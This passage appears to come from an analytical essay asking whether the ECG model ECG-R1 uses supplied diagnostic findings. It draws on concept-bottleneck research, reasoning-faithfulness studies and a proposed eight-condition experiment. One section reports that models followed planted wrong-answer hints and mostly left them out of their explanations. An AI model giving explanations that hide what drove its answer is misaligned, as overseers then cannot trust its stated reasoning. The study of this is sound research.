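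The same subtraction shows that ECG-R1 has a different kind of problem. In the example, the true finding doesn't contain enough information to make the diagnosis. The benchmark's supplied findings do, because its software derives each diagnosis from them, and Hulu-Med 32B scored 99.29% when given them. ECG-R1-RL scored 22.60% with the same findings, so about 77 points of its loss come from how it responds to them.

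### Correcting only some of the findings

Correcting one error can also make a diagnosis wrong if other errors remain. Suppose a model adds its scores for a wide QRS complex and notched R waves, and diagnoses left bundle branch block if the total exceeds 1.2. A patient has a wide QRS complex for another reason and no notches, so the correct scores are 1.0 and 0. The model gives scores of 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9, and correctly rules out the block. If a doctor corrects only the first score, the total becomes 1.4 and the model wrongly diagnoses the block. If the doctor corrects both, the total is 1.0 and the model rules out the block again.

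Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often this happens. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define

harm(S) = average penalty after correcting S − average penalty with no corrections

A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse. Each model learned to identify 200 bird species using 50 concepts and a separate channel for other information. Part of the training rewarded good predictions after all 50 concepts had been corrected. Correcting all 50 concepts then did no harm on average, but 91.2% of the sampled correction sequences passed through a stage where predictions were worse than with no correction. Adding a training penalty for each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%.

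The 91.2% figure counts any increase in the average penalty, however small, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. The largest increase along a sequence averaged only 0.0054 before the extra training and 0.0004 after it. Still, the result shows that a model can respond well to a complete set of corrections but badly when given only some of them. Verghese and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar combinations of corrected and uncorrected information. They suggest a link with shortcut learning, since a model may come to depend on patterns in its own errors, but they don't test this directly.

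Partial information may have had a similar effect on ECG-R1. In the Yes-or-No follow-up by Oh and colleagues, ECG-R1-RL's accuracy on PTB-XL cases that required at least four findings fell from 83.96% on the opening question to 78.68% when the prompt contained up to a quarter of the findings. The other three models, none of which specialises in ECGs, stayed level or improved slightly. A true finding can mislead when the rest are missing. For example, a wide QRS complex suggests left bundle branch block even in a patient whose other findings rule it out.

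### Leaky models that accept corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be useful and even necessary, because named concepts rarely include everything that helps to predict a label, and a model restricted to them may be inaccurate. When the bird photographs had only 22 named concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds. A model with an extra channel for other information identified 73.31% and gained more from corrections overall.

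Correcting the concepts in such a model doesn't automatically improve its predictions. Some leaky designs hardly improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts, but did improve after training that penalised errors made with all the concepts corrected. This training also changed which concepts the leaky model relied on. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five most important concepts were among the five that the non-leaky model used, compared with 2.01 without the extra training. Two separately trained non-leaky models shared 4.45 of the five.

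Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions for harmless leakage. The model must keep the useful information that the named concepts leave out, and it must store the information about each concept in the part that a correction overwrites. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can still do any amount of harm when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions. This is less of a refutation than it seems, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions can't guarantee useful corrections unless the second part of the model is suitably trained.

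These results partly support the third view, since a model can benefit from information that has no clinical name. They also suggest that whether a model accepts corrections depends heavily on practice. ECG-R1's training rewarded it for findings it wrote itself, which is different from practice in using someone else's.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

A correction can give either kind of model an input unlike anything in its training. ECG-R1, for example, may have learned how findings relate to left bundle branch block and still respond badly when its prompt contains 18 answered questions.

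The comparison fails because language models receive corrections as text. In a concept bottleneck model, a correction replaces a number in a fixed place, so the model cannot misinterpret instructions or output a request for further findings. Poor accuracy after correction can therefore be a sure sign of leakage in a concept bottleneck model, but in ECG-R1 it could also come from the wording or the answer format.

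Supplied text also doesn't overwrite what the model has encoded from the recording. If ECG-R1 has represented the QRS complex as narrow, that representation remains after "140 ms" is added to the prompt. The model then has conflicting information, and its training may not have taught it which to use.

### Three explanations for the same failure

The claim that ECG-R1 "can't use the steps" could mean any of the following:

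- **It lacks the knowledge.** The model has not learned that this combination of a wide QRS complex, deep S waves in V1 and V2 and notched lateral R waves indicates left bundle branch block.
- **It has the knowledge but doesn't use it to diagnose.** The model could answer a textbook question about the block, but it identifies the block on a tracing in some other way.
- **It uses the knowledge but can't show this in the required format.** The findings do affect its diagnosis, but it then chooses the third option or fails to follow the question.

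The explanation also depends on which knowledge is in question. Seeing that a QRS complex is wide is a different skill from knowing what a wide complex means. The guided question states that the complex is wide, so it tests only the second skill.

Some evidence suggests that ECG-R1 still has much of the textbook knowledge. It usually chose the right criterion in the step-by-step exam, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it came from, did well on the guided question. Neither result is conclusive, because choosing a criterion for a named diagnosis is easier than working from findings to a diagnosis, and specialist training may have damaged some of the original model's knowledge.

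### Testing whether the stated reasoning matters

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the reasons they state. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 100 medical exam questions and explain their reasoning. They then blanked out the information behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

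Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations often didn't reflect how the models reached their answers. But exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor might also give the same answer with one clue missing. The researchers also point out that removing a clue corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. However, the models initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so the rate of corrections is based on very few questions.

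Their other main test gives clearer evidence. When they added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two models almost never did. An explanation can therefore leave out something that strongly influenced the answer.

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed the reasoning instead of removing it. They took explanations written by two medical image models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and had another language model alter one clinical detail in each, such as whether the heart was enlarged. They then checked whether the answer changed to match. For questions with a fixed set of answers, this depended on how they supplied the altered text:

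| How the model received the altered reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, as evidence to trust | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In the prompt, as "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| As words the model had apparently just written | 73.5% | 61.6% |

The first row alone would suggest that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores such reasoning, while the last row alone would suggest that it mostly follows it. Rewording the explanations without changing any clinical detail altered fewer than 4% of answers, so the changes in meaning mattered. But LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged only about 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal" practically changes the answer. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models can follow a chain of four findings.

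Even a model's own unaltered explanation can lower its accuracy. When Bhowal and Mahanta returned MedGemma's explanations to it as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 80.8% to 71.8%. MedGemma had written all of that text itself, so the fall can't show that it lacked the knowledge in the text. LLaVA-Med's accuracy hardly changed.

For ECG-R1, altering the steps would be more informative than removing them. If changing the QRS duration in the steps reverses the diagnosis, the model must be able to connect QRS duration to the diagnosis. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may be unable to connect them, or it may give more weight to the recording than to the text.

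### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. One method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the QRS duration, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the information is present in some form.

However, a probe for a wide QRS complex might succeed only by detecting the model's diagnosis of left bundle branch block, which always widens the complex. A better test would use only patients with the block and have the probe distinguish a QRS duration of 130 ms from one of 160 ms. Even if the probe succeeded, the model might not use the information. A failed probe wouldn't prove that the information is absent, because the model could store it in a form too complicated for a small classifier to read.

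To test whether a model uses information it represents internally, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the diagnosis changes. Espinosa Zarlenga compares steering language models in this way with correcting a concept. Suppose researchers shifted ECG-R1's representation of the QRS duration from 140 to 90 ms. If the model then stopped diagnosing the block, but equally large shifts in other directions didn't have this effect, it would probably be using something like the duration. This wouldn't show that the model connects the representation with the words "QRS duration" in a prompt, which it must also do to answer the guided question.

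### Retraining the model on the answer format

Brief retraining could test whether the question format prevents ECG-R1 from using knowledge it already has. Researchers could teach it when to choose the third option and when to commit to Yes or No, then repeat the guided question. If training on a few hundred examples raised its score close to 100%, the knowledge was probably there already.

The examples must not teach the medicine that the test is meant to measure. A study by Chen and colleagues shows how hard this is to avoid. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about medical images and then had it mark organs with boxes. The original model could draw boxes, but their average overlap with the correct ones was only 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on answers alone raised the model's accuracy on closed questions in one collection from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it then produced no usable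 box in 418 attempts.

They then added examples with shuffled boxes to the training. The model went back to producing a box every time, but the average overlap was only 0.02. Adding 1,391 examples with correct boxes instead raised the overlap to 0.39, or 0.36 on images the model hadn't trained on.

Chen and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that producing a box is different from finding an organ. But training with either shuffled or correct boxes doesn't show how much the model could still locate after training on answers alone, because shuffled boxes teach it that position is unrelated to the image, and correct boxes teach it to locate organs.

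The retraining examples for ECG-R1 could come from another subject, such as deciding whether a set of blood tests is enough to diagnose anaemia, to teach the format without any ECG criteria. If guided accuracy then rose, the model probably already had the ECG knowledge. If it didn't, the knowledge might be missing, or the training might not have carried over to ECGs.

### How much the collapse counts as evidence

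Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations. Let N be the explanation that ECG-R1 doesn't use findings to diagnose, U the explanation that it does, and E the collapse. Then

P(N given E) / P(U given E) = [P(N) / P(U)] × [P(E given N) / P(E given U)]

The first ratio on the right gives the odds before seeing the collapse. The second, the only one that depends on the evidence, compares how likely the collapse would be under each explanation.

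Suppose someone considers N and U equally likely at first. They think a collapse has a 50% chance under N, where the model doesn't use findings, and a 5% chance under U, where it does. A collapse is therefore 10 times as likely under N, so seeing one raises the probability of N from 50% to about 91%. The interpretation in the first version of the benchmark paper was roughly this, though it included no such figures.

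Now suppose they learn that ECG-R1 often chooses the third option even when the evidence is complete. That habit would make its guided accuracy collapse whether or not it used findings. If the collapse has a 90% chance under either explanation, the second ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the result favours neither explanation and the probability of N stays at 50%.

A model that ignored the supplied findings could repeat its first answer and keep its initial accuracy of 85.86%, so its accuracy shouldn't collapse. A score of 22.60% must have some other cause, such as a problem with the format, and once that cause is known, the collapse is little evidence of whether the model uses findings.

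The Yes-or-No result is also inconclusive, because repeating the first answer would score almost as well. A useful test needs conditions in which the explanations predict very different results.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Such a test could independently vary whether the third option is available, whether the ECG is attached, and whether the supplied steps are true or false, giving eight conditions. The false steps should form a consistent chain that leads to the opposite diagnosis. For a patient with first-degree AV block, they could give a PR interval of 160 ms when the recording shows 240 ms.

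The table shows what each explanation predicts for ECG-R1-RL on PTB-XL. The percentages are rough estimates of how often the model's answer would match the patient's true diagnosis.

| Condition | Textbook rules missing (first view) | Rules known but unused (first or third view) | Rules used, but hidden by the format (second view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No, ECG, true steps | About 86% | About 86% | 90% or more |
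| Yes or No, ECG, false steps | About 86% | About 86% | Well below 50% |
| Yes or No, no ECG, true steps | About 50% | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Yes or No, no ECG, false steps | About 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Third option added, ECG attached | Little change | Little change | Most answers become the third option |
| Third option added, no ECG | Mostly guesses or the third option | Little change | Most answers become the third option |

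(The last two rows each cover both true and false steps.)

Without the ECG, the steps are the only useful information, so the model's answers show whether it has learned what the findings mean. With the ECG and false steps, the text and the recording point to opposite diagnoses, so the answer shows which influences the model more. The conditions without the ECG can't show this by themselves, because a model may rely on supplied text only when it has nothing else. Bhowal and Mahanta found that both of their models followed altered text more often when a plain grey image replaced the real one.

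Oh and colleagues have run three of the eight conditions on ECG-R1-RL, all with true steps. Two offered the third option, one with the ECG and one without it, and the other offered only Yes or No, with the ECG. They didn't test Yes or No without the ECG, or any condition with false steps. They paired the true steps with an unrelated ECG, which also creates a conflict, but the third option was available and ECG-R1-RL rarely gave a diagnosis.

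The explanations can also be true together. ECG-R1 clearly has some trouble with the third option, so its results could match the last column when that option is available and another column when it isn't. The Yes-or-No conditions are therefore the ones that would show whether it knows and uses the rules.

A model that still follows the recording when given false steps may have ignored the steps, or it may have checked them and found the mistake. Researchers could tell which by giving it correct steps for the cases it first got wrong. It should then fix many of those errors if it checks the steps, but not if it ignores them. Researchers could also ask the model separately whether the steps match the recording.

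The false chains should be as long as the true ones, because length itself may have an effect. In the Yes-or-No follow-up on PTB-XL, none of ECG-R1-RL's replies gave the missing third option when the prompt contained half the findings or fewer. The share was 12.3% when the prompt contained between half and three quarters of the findings, and 5.6% when it contained more than three quarters. It would also help to repeat some conditions with the steps written as the model's own words, since this made a large difference for LLaVA-Med.

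No version of this experiment can distinguish between the first and third views. Under both, the model may diagnose straight from the recording. The views differ on whether the pattern it uses is medically sound, and finding that out requires edited recordings or tests at new hospitals.

The experiment would require few resources, since the benchmark and ECG-R1 are both publicly available. Running all eight conditions on PTB-XL would require 8 × 3,084 = 24,672 answers. Oh and colleagues ran ECG-R1 through the full exam on that archive, which has 34,145 questions, in 12 hours on a single graphics processor.
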